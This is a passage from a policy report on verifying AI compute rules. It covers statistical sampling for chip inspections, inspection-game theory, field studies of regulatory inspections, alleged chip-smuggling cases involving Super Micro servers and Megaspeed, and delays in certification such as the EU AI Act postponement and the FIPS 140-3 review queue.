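| Twelve a year | 53% | 91% | over 99% |

The high figures are probably too optimistic. They are calculated as if each visit had an independent chance of detecting cheating, but a trick that fools the first inspector will often fool the second.

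Even monthly visits catch a 29-day run only about half the time. A developer with 100,000 chips could finish the same run in three days, which would cut the chance of detection to about 7%. No plausible number of visits solves this, so inspectors have to look for traces of past work as well as work in progress. If logs survive for two years after a three-month violation, an inspector has 2.25 years to find it. One visit every four years then has a 36% chance of detecting the violation, provided that old logs reveal as much as a live run.

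### How many chips to check

Once on site, the inspector usually can't check every chip. Suppose the operator declares N chips, d of them are missing, and the inspector checks n chosen at random. The chance that every check finds a chip in place is

(N − d)/N × (N − d − 1)/(N − 1) × … × (N − d − n + 1)/(N − n + 1)

and the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 minus that product. If 100 of 10,000 chips are missing, the first check finds a chip in place with probability 9,900/10,000, the second with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. After 295 checks the product has fallen to about 0.05, so the inspector has a 95% chance of having found at least one gap. For a quick estimate, divide 3 by the missing share, which gives 300 here.

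| Missing chips out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,590 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

The number of checks needed depends mainly on the smallest share of missing chips the verifier wants to detect. For a given share, the size of the site hardly matters. Detecting a 1% loss among 100,000 chips with 95% confidence takes 298 checks. The US remote-access rule takes effect at about 750 H100 chips, which is 0.75% of a 100,000-chip site, and detecting a loss of that size with the same confidence takes about 400 checks.

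If all 295 sampled chips are in place, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 100 chips are missing overall, but cannot conclude that every chip is present.

The formula also assumes that the inspector picks chips independently, which is easy to get wrong. Servers commonly hold eight AI chips, and an operator that sells chips on the side may well sell whole servers. An inspector who checks all eight chips in each of 37 servers has checked 296 chips, but if the 100 missing chips were removed as 12 or 13 whole servers, the chance of finding a gap is only about 31%. Checking one chip in each of 295 servers brings the chance back to about 95%, but takes longer because the inspector has to visit eight times as many servers.

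Individual checks can fail too. If an operator fills gaps with dummy hardware that inspectors recognise only 80% of the time, the sample has to grow to about 370.

Honest operators also have chips out for repair. If 20 of the 10,000 chips are with the manufacturer, a sample of 295 will include at least one of them about 45% of the time. A verifier who treats one empty slot as proof of diversion would wrongly accuse nearly half of such sites. The operator should therefore hand over its repair records before it learns which chips are in the sample, so that it cannot tailor the records to explain the missing ones.

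The verifier should draw the sample itself, if possible from the supplier's list of serial numbers, and reveal it only on arrival. The formula works for records as well as hardware, and the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit's scheme for checking training runs is based on it.

### Random timing and published rates

The analysis so far assumes that the company ignores the inspector's plans, but a real company would take them into account. Game theorists study this problem as an inspection game, a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party obeys a rule that it may want to break. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the aim as a scheme that ideally induces legal behaviour even if any violator acts strategically. The models began with arms control in the 1960s, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002)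 surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance.

In the simplest model, a company chooses whether to violate the rules and a regulator chooses whether to inspect. No predictable pair of choices is stable. If the regulator always inspects, the company complies and the inspections waste money. If the regulator then stops inspecting, the company violates the rules.

Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to the company, the penalty is $100 million, and an inspection has an 80% chance of detecting the violation. The company is indifferent between complying and violating when the chance of inspection is 12.5%, because 0.125 × 0.8 × $100 million = $10 million. If an inspection costs the regulator $200,000 and catching a violation is worth $20 million to the public, inspecting is worthwhile only if the company violates at least 1.25% of the time. If neither side commits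 to a strategy in advance, the equilibrium is a 12.5% inspection rate and a 1.25% violation rate, so some violations continue. Raising the penalty to $200 million would halve the inspection rate but leave the violation rate at 1.25%, since that rate depends only on the regulator's costs and benefits.

The regulator can do better by announcing its inspection rate before the company acts and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If it commits to a 13% chance of inspection, the expected penalty is $10.4 million and the company complies. So a regulator should publish its inspection rate and keep the dates secret. The January 2026 export rule gives no such rate. Commitment is also hard to sustain for an agency short of money, because a programme that deters everyone finds no violations and looks easy to cut.

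Inspection dates have to remain unpredictable after a visit as well as before it. If a regulator visits each site exactly once a year, on a random day, an operator inspected on 3 February knows it will not be inspected again for almost eleven months. Drawing lots every month, with a 1 in 12 chance of a visit for each site, avoids this. However, coverage would be uneven, with 35% of sites getting no visit in a given year and 26% getting two or more.

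The best evidence on fixed calendars comes from US air quality monitoring. To save money, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets many monitoring sites measure particle pollution on only one day in six, and publishes the year's dates in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure the air on the other five days. Across 1,193 sites between 2001 and 2013, pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days.

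That average is small, but the gap depended on the stakes. It exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the level of the annual standard, and it disappeared when pollution was far below that level. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, or around more than 800 monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. The gap closed where the EPA retired a monitor. Coincidence seems unlikely to explain all of these patterns.

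Local governments, which bear some of the cost when a county fails, may have helped. Cities were 10% more likely to issue a warning asking residents to drive less and save energy if the day was monitored. This gives compute inspectors a reason to consider who else knows the inspection date. A landlord or regional ministry that wants a data centre to stay open could pass it on.

Zou doubts that random dates, the natural remedy, are practical for these monitors, because staff must collect filters by hand and send them to a laboratory. A random schedule drawn up at the start of the year might also leak. Measuring more often seems to help. At sites that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although some signs of gaming remained. In 1993 the EPA estimated that a site cost about $21,000 a year if it measured every sixth day and $41,000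 if it measured daily, so six times the coverage cost about twice as much. Continuous power metering at a data centre might likewise be a cheaper way to add coverage than extra visits.

The reliability of continuous records depends on whoever runs the meter. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested more than 1,300 US pollution monitors for strategic shutdowns and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. A data centre operator could also strategically shut off a power meter or job log, so a verifier should compare the dates of any gaps with the dates when the operator had something to hide.

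### Rewarding self-reports

Inspection is also more effective if companies have a reason to report their own violations before an inspection. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added self-reporting to the standard model of law enforcement. They found that it saves the regulator resources, because it need not detect people who report themselves, and that it reduces the risk those people bear, because they face a certain sanction instead of an uncertain one.

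The regulator should set the reduced penalty for self-reporting just below what a silent violator can expect to pay. With a 4% chance of a $250 million penalty, a silent violator expects to lose $10 million, so a violator offered a $9.9 million penalty for reporting should take it. Deterrence hardly changes, because breaking the rule still costs about $10 million. The 96% discount makes up for the 96% chance of paying nothing that a violator gives up by reporting.

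The discount for confessing works only if companies face a high enough chance of being caught. If budget cuts reduce that chance to 1%, staying silent costs an expected $2.5 million, so companies won't pay $9.9 million to confess. A company that learns of an inspection next week faces an 80% chance of detection, which raises its expected penalty to $200 million, so it will confess even for a much smaller discount. The full discount should therefore end as soon as a company has reason to expect an inspection, or companies will wait until then to report.

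A company might also confess to a small violation to distract from a large one. For example, a developer could admit that it reported one run late and hope that the regulator would not look for another. Companies that report violations should therefore get a lower penalty for what they disclosed, but the same chance of inspection as everyone else.

### Whether more inspections help

Field studies seem to conflict on whether extra inspections are worth paying for. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an environmental regulator in India to double the inspection rate for one group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. But Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, found a sizeable benefit from random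 workplace inspections in California.

The California study compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that the state's safety regulator had not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The effect seemed to last at least five years, and the researchers found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or jobs. They counted injuries from insurance claims rather than the logs employers keep for the regulator, because inspectors often find those logs incomplete and order firms to improve them, which can make it look as if the inspection caused injuries. A compute verifier will face the same problem. Reported incidents may rise after an operator's first serious inspection, which can be a good sign if the operator is keeping better records.

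Some of the conflict comes from which visits the researchers studied. The Indian regulator already knew roughly whom to visit. Half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be the dirtiest might receive ten. The experiment added random visits, and inspectors found fewer extreme violators on these than on the visits the regulator chose. Duflo and colleagues estimate that visits chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less direct than the finding that compliance barely rose.

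In California, the regulator drew names at random from hazardous industries, so it had already done some targeting. The California study also compared getting a random inspection with not getting one, whereas the Indian plants mostly went from some inspections to more, and a first visit probably has more effect than a fifth visit.

The violations also differ in how easily a company can return to them. A factory owner who fits a guard to a saw after an inspection has little reason to remove it, and some owners may not have known about the danger. Pollution control costs money every day it runs, and a plant can turn it off once the inspector has left. Zou found that pollution fell on monitored days and returned to normal afterwards. Extra visits should achieve more where the remedy lasts than where the company can easily undo it.

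A later US study supports targeting. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that randomly assigned federal safety inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over the next five years. They calculate that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where they would prevent the most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have worked nearly as well, so targeting could help even an agency that can rank risks but can't predict how each company will respond.

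These studies do not measure the deterrent in the first formula. Levine says his method cannot show how the threat of inspection affects workplaces that are never inspected. If the threat made every firm in California a little safer, the comparison group would be safer too, and the study would not detect the effect. Random visits may therefore be worth more than these studies suggest.

### What carries over to AI compute

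A developer can respond to a known inspection date more easily than most factories can. In the air-quality data, large gaps were more common in counties with many wood-product plants, which run at roughly 60% of capacity and so can move work between days. Coal plants run around the clock, so moving work would be expensive. Training is more like production at the wood-product plants, because developers routinely save a run's progress and can stop and resume. Pausing 10,000 chips for two days wastes 480,000 chip-hours, or about $1 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer could recover much of that by using the chips for other work during the visit.

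Targeting inspections should also help in compute verification, if the signals are good. The Indian regulator's targeting helped even though its information on pollution was poor. Compute verifiers can target sites with unexplained chip-hours, power bills that don't match the inventory, or declared totals just under a threshold. Some random visits are still necessary, because a company that knows the signals can avoid triggering them, and a verifier who visits only suspicious sites never learns which violations the signals miss.

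Suppose a verifier can make 24 visits a year to 20 sites. It could assign 12 by lottery and divide the other 12 equally among the three sites with the worst discrepancies, all on unannounced dates. An ordinary site would then expect 0.6 visits a year and a suspicious one 4.6. If each visit had an 80% chance of detecting a violation, the chance of catching a three-month violation in progress would be about 11% at an ordinary site and 60% at a suspicious one. Spreading the 24 visits evenly would make it 21% at every site, which is better only if discrepancies are nearly useless for predicting violations.

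The field studies apply poorly to short training runs. A plant that pollutes this year will probably pollute next year, so an inspector who misses it gets another chance, whereas a developer may need to break a compute rule only once. But the developer presumably means to use the trained model, so the model and its training records, unlike smoke, can remain as evidence long after the chips have been switched to other work.

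Unlike factories, chips can also be moved. An operator could show 5,000 chips at one site on Monday, truck them to another and show them again on Friday. To prevent this, inspectors should record serial numbers at both sites and visit sites with the same owner on the same day. Even a perfect count is little evidence of where the chips will be next month, so for export rules the frequency of visits matters about as much as the size of the sample.

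Finally, there are few large operators. A regulator with 20 of them can inspect every one each year, which the Indian and Californian agencies could not do. Raising the yearly chance of inspection from 5% to 100% cuts the penalty needed to deter a $10 million violation from $250 million to $12.5 million, if inspections detect 80% of violations and the evidence lasts until the visit. But the industry is too small for a trial with 409 companies in each group. A 9% fall, which is a success for injuries, would also leave most of the problem in place for concealed training runs, because a single concealed run may be the one the rule exists to prevent.

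Verifiers can still measure their own detection probability by staging violations. A cooperative operator removes some servers or runs an unlisted job, and inspectors who haven't been told try to detect it. If they succeed in 16 of 20 trials, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. With a 5% chance of inspection, the penalty needed to deter the $10 million violation would be between about $210 million and $355 million.

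## Inspecting sites, and what export enforcement has missed

In the earlier examples, an inspection had an 80% chance of finding a violation. To approach that rate, inspectors have to enter the right rooms and tell a working server from an empty case. The best-documented evidence of how well inspectors do this comes from US export controls on AI chips, because prosecutors have described how people allegedly deceived the inspectors.

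### A visit from notice to follow-up

Most of the procedure comes from stocktaking and arms control. It starts with a written right of entry. A US official has no power to walk into a building in Malaysia, so the right has to come from the host government or from terms the buyer accepted in the licence or sales contract. Those terms should cover storage rooms, loading bays and closed crates as well as the data hall, and they should bind the landlord, since many operators rent their space. They should also set a consequence for refusal, such as a stop on further shipments, because otherwise an operator with something to hide will refuse.

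Some notice is hard to avoid, because somebody has to unlock the racks and escort inspectors around high-voltage equipment. But an operator that hears on Monday about a visit on Friday has four days to borrow servers from another site. One compromise is to require the operator to keep an escort on call all year, so that inspectors can name the building just a few hours before they arrive.

On site, the inspector compares the machines with the declaration in both directions. The inspector looks for a sample of the machines on the supplier's list, which reveals missing chips, and looks up a sample of the machines on the floor in that list, which reveals undeclared ones. If a site had 10,000 declared chips and 2,000 undeclared ones, the first check would find nothing wrong, but 17 chips picked at random from the floor would have a 95% chance of including an undeclared one.

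A serial number usually appears on the shipping box, on the server's case and in the hardware's memory. People can move labels, so the inspector should ask the operator to display the stored number on screen and should compare it with the label. Because the software that displays the number belongs to the operator, a cryptographically signed report from the chip would be better evidence where the hardware supports it.

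The inspector also has to check that the servers work. The inspector picks some of the sampled machines and asks the operator to run a short calculation whose answer and approximate duration the inspector already knows, while a colleague watches the power meter. At the 1.4 kilowatts per chip used earlier, 30 servers with eight chips each need about 340 kilowatts including cooling, and empty cases need none. The test interrupts customers' work for a few minutes, so the access terms should provide for it. Servers still in crates are harder to test. Staff can unpack a few and connect them to power, which takes hours, or the inspector can seal the crates and come back after installation.

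A seal is a numbered tag or strip that breaks visibly when someone opens whatever it closes. It can't prevent tampering, but while it stays intact, the inspector's count remains valid after the visit. Seals work well on crates and spare-parts cages, which should stay shut, but poorly on busy racks. If 5% of chips fail each year (an assumption), technicians at a 10,000-chip site replace about ten a week, and each repair breaks a seal. For racks, a camera on the loading bay is more useful, because a server normally has to pass it to leave the building. Operators should also find it easier to accept, because it doesn't record screens or customer data. The footage should go straight to storage that the operator cannot edit.

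The people who handle the machines are better interview sources than the managers who signed the declaration. A technician can say when a row of racks arrived, who unloaded it and what broke last, and the inspector can compare the answers with delivery notes and the repair log. Inspectors should interview staff separately, after confirming each person's identity and employer.

Before leaving, the inspector gives the operator a list of discrepancies and a date for explaining them. The follow-up visit should be unannounced and include some machines from the first count, since an operator that has just passed an inspection may think it safe to move them. For exports, a good time to visit is a few weeks after the declared installation date, when the servers should be unpacked and running.

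### Video walkthroughs

In a video walkthrough, someone at the site carries a camera and an inspector directs it from an office. Avellar considers this less resource-intensive than a visit but easier to stage, for instance with AI-generated footage, and would reserve on-site inspections for high-risk exports. The costs in the table are assumptions for illustration.

| | Visit | Video walkthrough |
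|---|---|---|
| Cost per check | $20,000 for two inspectors travelling abroad | $1,000 for half a day of an inspector's time |
| Checks for $1 million | 50 | 1,000 |
| What the inspector can examine | Any room, crate or machine the access terms cover | Whatever the person with the camera can reach and chooses to show |
| What an operator needs to stage it | Convincing dummies or borrowed servers | The same, or another building, or false footage |

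A verifier can make twenty video calls for the price of one visit, but an operator that stages a convincing fake site can use it for all twenty. Video is therefore best for sites that the verifier has little reason to suspect, and for updates between visits. The inspector can make staging harder by waiting until the call to choose which serial numbers to check, asking for a particular server to be switched off while the camera is on the power meter, and having someone unconnected with the operator hold the camera.

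Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology judged five categories of location check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with one of the researchers. Video fell short on security. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, which times a chip's reply to a known server, met all four criteria.

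The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare those two methods. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than the other method in any scenario, although a simulation can only include the evasions its designers thought of. The researchers still recommend physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up a suspicion.

### Officers and end-use checks

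In what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls an end-use check, an officer visits a foreign buyer to confirm that controlled goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the buyer uses them as declared. The *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) describes these checks as a critical element of the agency's efforts.

Few people are available to carry out inspections. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers overseas, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). By July 2026, 25 enforcement officials were stationed abroad, BIS head Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). He asked for enough money to raise that number to 65. He wanted to increase the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669, and said its officials had more cases and leads than they could handle.

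BIS requested $450 million for the whole agency in fiscal year 2027, compared with $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. It is hard to judge whether that would be enough. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that BIS has no long-term workforce plan and works out its staffing needs one budget at a time.

Kessler's main evidence of tougher enforcement is that BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The three settlements he lists concern chip-making equipment, chip-design software, and a mix of microelectronics and car software. For AI servers, he cites an indictment rather than a settlement. He doesn't give the number of end-use checks in his testimony, which is the figure a verifier would most want.

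If each of 25 officers made two checks a week for 45 weeks, BIS would make 2,250 a year, which is a rough ceiling. Those checks would have to cover every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. If one in ten went to a buyer of AI chips, the resulting 225 checks would provide decent coverage of large data centres but thin coverage of all the resellers, warehouses and start-ups through which a server can pass.

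### How many chips reached China

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 466,000 chips and a 90% confidence interval from 211,000 to about 1.1 million. Because some chips are much faster than others, Epoch AI also converts the total into Nvidia H100 equivalents, with a median of about 660,000 and an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is roughly 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's.

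Epoch AI, a research group, reached the figure from two sides and combined the results:

- **Chips leaving legal supply chains.** The researchers listed allegations from indictments and news investigations, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this for claims that may be false or exaggerated, then increased it for smuggling that nobody has detected. The median is 530,000.
- **Chips on sale in China.** They multiplied the number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), and added an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers. The median is 700,000.

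The detection rate matters most on the supply side. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China. If investigators and journalists detect 25% of smuggling, Epoch AI's median assumption, the true total is 600,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is under 190,000. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so the 25% is a guess, though a sensible one, based on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

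Two cases, the Super Micro servers and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 chips in the list of allegations, and no court has yet ruled on how many chips either one sent to China. If the Megaspeed allegation turned out to be wrong, the total would fall by about 40%.

Other estimates offer some support for Epoch AI's, but less than they seem to. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents over the two years. But Epoch AI took its figures for sellers and volumes from CNAS, so an error in those figures would affect all three estimates. It seems close to certain that at least tens of thousands of chips were smuggled, but it is much less clear whether the total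 was 200,000 or a million.

The detection rate also affects whether fines deter anyone. The maximum administrative fine is twice the value of the transaction, or about $374,000 per violation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. Brokers in Epoch AI's list resold chips for between 1.3 and 2.1 times what they paid. Someone who buys servers for $100 million and sells them for $200 million gains $100 million and risks a fine of $200 million, so the fine alone deters only if the chance of paying it exceeds 50%. If the servers sell for $130 million, the chance only has to exceed 15%. Prison and forfeiture also deter, but only people US authorities can reach.

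Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chip diversion, and later that the company had "repeatedly tested and sampled data centers around the world" and found none, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. On 1 December 2026 he told House committees that he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny that it had occurred. Gregory Meeks, a Democratic member, said Huang now agreed that some chips had reached China, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Мін'юст США запросив допомоги у Nvidia у розслідуванні можливої контрабанди чипів* reports.

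The sampling claim may well be true and still be weak evidence, because sampling data centres can only reveal chips missing from data centres. If a trading company buys servers, stores them in a warehouse and ships them on, those servers are never part of the population that Nvidia sampled.

### The Super Micro servers

Prosecutors allege this in the largest chip-smuggling indictment so far. They filed it under seal on 17 March 2026, and a New York federal court unsealed it two days later, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). It charges Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer; Steven Chang, a sales manager in Taiwan; and Willy Sun, a contractor. The indictment does not charge Super Micro, which says that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it is cooperating.

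A company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, allegedly at the direction of Liaw and Chang. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), citing the indictment, reports that at least $510 million worth went on to China. Officially, the servers were for the buyer's own use. Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (2026) reports that the defendants allegedly worked with the buyer's executives to give the manufacturer false documents.

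Comparing the chips' power needs with the buyer's data centre space might have raised suspicion before any site visit. Epoch AI estimates that the orders contained about 80,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, they would need about 110 megawatts. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the buyer, a Bangkok company, did not have the roughly 100 megawatts of data centre space required, and that Thailand as a whole has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation. Nvidia answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is not a red flag, and that companies use servers to raise money for data centre space.

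That is a fair reply for a first order, since a buyer may want servers before its building is finished, but it gets weaker with each further order. A seller could accept the growth plan and still hold the second shipment until it has seen the first one installed and running.

Super Micro's compliance team recorded a count of 2,107 servers during a check in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors allege that these were non-working dummies and that the real servers had already left for China. Scannell reports that one auditor was absent, allegedly enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense while Sun sent him photos and videos of the staged machines.

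If the allegations are true, almost every safeguard was missing. The inspectors accepted labels as proof of identity and did not switch on enough machines to notice that they were fakes. An interested party supplied the video, and the buyer was paying for an auditor's evening out. Running a handful of the servers probably would have helped. A bigger sample would not have, because the sample of 2,107 was already far larger than the roughly 300 checks needed statistically.

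By December 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was suspicious enough to inspect. A recording allegedly shows Sun and others moving serial-number labels on the eve of the inspection. Prosecutors also say that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm when he answered the inspectors' questions. The indictment came three months after the inspection, and ten or eleven months after the servers worth $510 million allegedly moved in April and May 2025.

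Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in November 2026 and agreed to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang remains at large, so the charges against both are unproven.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company whose chips were declared as bound for Malaysia. Epoch AI recounts that Bloomberg found the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia had catalogued servers at Megaspeed's sites equivalent to about 86,000. The suspicion against Megaspeed is based on the remaining chips, about 50,000 or 37% of the imports, which are unaccounted for.

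The chips missing from the catalogue were not necessarily smuggled, since some could have been in transit, in storage or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI considers the case uncertain enough that its model includes the possibility that no chips were diverted. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Huang has said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Even taken at face value, that count tests only correctness, because it confirms that 86,000 chips are where Megaspeed said they were but does not show where the others went. An inspector with the import records could have tested completeness by drawing seven serial numbers from them at random. With 37% of the chips absent, that sample would have had a 96% chance of including at least one chip that nobody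 could produce.

Access was another problem. Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia visited a Malaysian data centre in connection with Megaspeed, and suspended shipments after learning that it was not allowed to open certain boxes at one site. Suspending shipments was the right response, but it apparently did not hold or came late. The Business Times' *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a reprinted New York Times investigation, reports that Nvidia says it had put Megaspeed on a block list by the summer of 2025. According to shipping records, more than $800 million of equipment containing Nvidia chips still reached Megaspeed over the next eight months.

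The length of the supply chain may be one explanation. Huang told senators that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which then sell finished systems, and that Nvidia knows little about where those systems go. A block list works only if every server maker and distributor applies it too. Staffing may also have contributed, since only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees work on its global trade compliance team.

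The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in late 2024, according to Interfax-Ukraine. In June 2025, a department official and the Singapore police questioned the company's chair about whether technology meant for Malaysia had gone to China. The US government put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in late November 2026, about two years after the investigation began. The Straits Times reports that prosecutors were still gathering evidence on 1 December and might never bring charges, and that they regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target (*US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help*).

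Nvidia now plans physical inspections after chips arrive at customers' sites, and will require cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the checks or what happens to a customer who fails one, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

### Small shipments through third countries

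C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that analyses trade and company records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total.

Nobody seems to have disguised the goods very carefully, because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents and trade data mentioned explicitly. Enforcement apparently failed because no authority compared the onward shipment with the original sale. C4ADS published its findings in September 2026, between about eight months and more than three years after the shipments. The evidence is indirect, since trade records show that a shipment crossed a border but not who finally used the chips. C4ADS says only that the chips "likely" reached Chinese end users, and that its totals almost certainly understate the real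 volume.

The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server with eight advanced chips. At the assumed $20,000 a visit, inspecting every such sale would add about 7% to its cost, and BIS does not have enough officers to do it. Matching records would be cheaper. If sellers registered serial numbers at the first export, which BIS's new monthly reports apparently do not require, a customs office could flag a chip declared for Malaysia when its serial number appeared on a form for Hong Kong.

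## Managing the period before certification is available

A register of serial numbers could start soon, because sellers already have the numbers. Other checks have to wait for certification, a formal finding by an authorised body that a product, site or organisation meets a stated standard. Legislators can require certification long before anyone can issue it, and verifiers have to decide what to accept in the meantime.

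### How the gap opens

Certification takes several steps, and most of them cannot start until the previous one ends. Someone writes the standard, an accreditation body approves laboratories or auditors to test against it, the laboratories test the products, and often a government office reviews their reports. If the standard takes 18 months, accreditation 6, testing 3 and review 12 (all assumptions), the first certificate arrives after 39 months. A law that came into force two years after work on the standard began would take effect 15 months before that certificate. The wait is longer if the chips lack the feature to be tested, because new ones have to be designed. Some laws allow for a delay, such as the Illinois law whose audits start in 2028.

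When a duty is due to start and there are still no certificates, one of three things happens:

- **The legislature postpones the duty.** Nobody has to comply yet, and the public goes without the protection.
- **The duty applies on the operator's word alone.** Training-compute figures are in this position today. It suits operators who are willing to lie.
- **Deployment waits.** Operators cannot sell, install or export the product until someone certifies it, even if nothing is wrong with it. The January 2026 US export rule would have this effect if no qualified laboratory were free to test the chips.

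### The EU's postponement

Legislators postponed the deadline for the EU AI Act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, because the means of complying were not ready. This is the best-documented recent case of a delay for that reason, although the duties concern how people use AI rather than how much compute went into it.

The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

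The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the reason for the delay is to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in place. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, adds that standards make it easier to turn legal requirements into working procedures, and that work on them continues. *EU Omnibus Delay Reshapes Regulatory Compliance Timeline*, an article by the vendor AI CERTs, reports that the notified bodies (organisations authorised to assess products) and the national authorities were not fully ready either.

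The main objection reported in the same article comes from consumer groups, who say the pause could weaken safeguards in sensitive areas. Parliament passed the text by 423 votes to 57, but 174 members abstained, so support was less solid than the margin suggests.

Another objection concerned timing. CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* warned that if negotiations ran past August 2026, regulators could technically pursue breaches that the new law might later pardon. According to the law firm Cooley, the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. A company that had paid to be ready in August got little for it, while a competitor that bet on a delay saved the money, so more companies will probably bet on a delay next time.

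The European Commission had proposed a more flexible design. According to the law firm CMS, the duties would have applied 6 months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other tools were available, or 12 months after for AI built into products, and no later than the present dates. If the Commission had confirmed this on 1 March 2027, the duties for stand-alone AI would have started on 1 September, three months before the present date.

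The final text uses fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but can arrive before the standards are ready, as the original date did. A trigger tied to the standards' completion avoids that, but it gives companies that help write the standards a reason to work slowly. A trigger with a backstop date limits this problem and seems the better model for compute rules, because nobody can predict when the technology will be ready.

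### The queue for cryptographic modules

Even when a standard and accredited laboratories exist, the final review can take longer than everything else. The Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), run by the US standards agency NIST and Canada's Centre for Cyber Security, provides the best public record of such delays. A cryptographic module is the hardware or software that encrypts data, signs messages and stores the keys. The programme is relevant to AI chips because a chip's signed report about itself is only as trustworthy as the part that holds the signing key.

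When a US federal agency requires encryption, it cannot deploy a cryptographic module until the module is validated. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (CMVP) treats data protected by an unvalidated module as unprotected plaintext. For validation, an accredited laboratory tests the module against the FIPS 140-3 standard, and then CMVP staff review the laboratory's report. Requiring agencies to wait is easy to enforce but hard to justify on engineering grounds, because a module that has passed its laboratory tests protects data about as well before the certificate arrives as after.

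The wait for a FIPS 140-3 review was 647 days in October 2023 and 728 days by May 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*, from a consultancy that helps companies through the process. Only 19 modules had completed validation under the new standard by then. In June 2024 the CMVP began to issue interim validations, on these conditions:

- The programme had received the module before 1 January 2024.
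- An accredited laboratory had fully tested the module, recommended it for validation, and signed a checklist of requirements.
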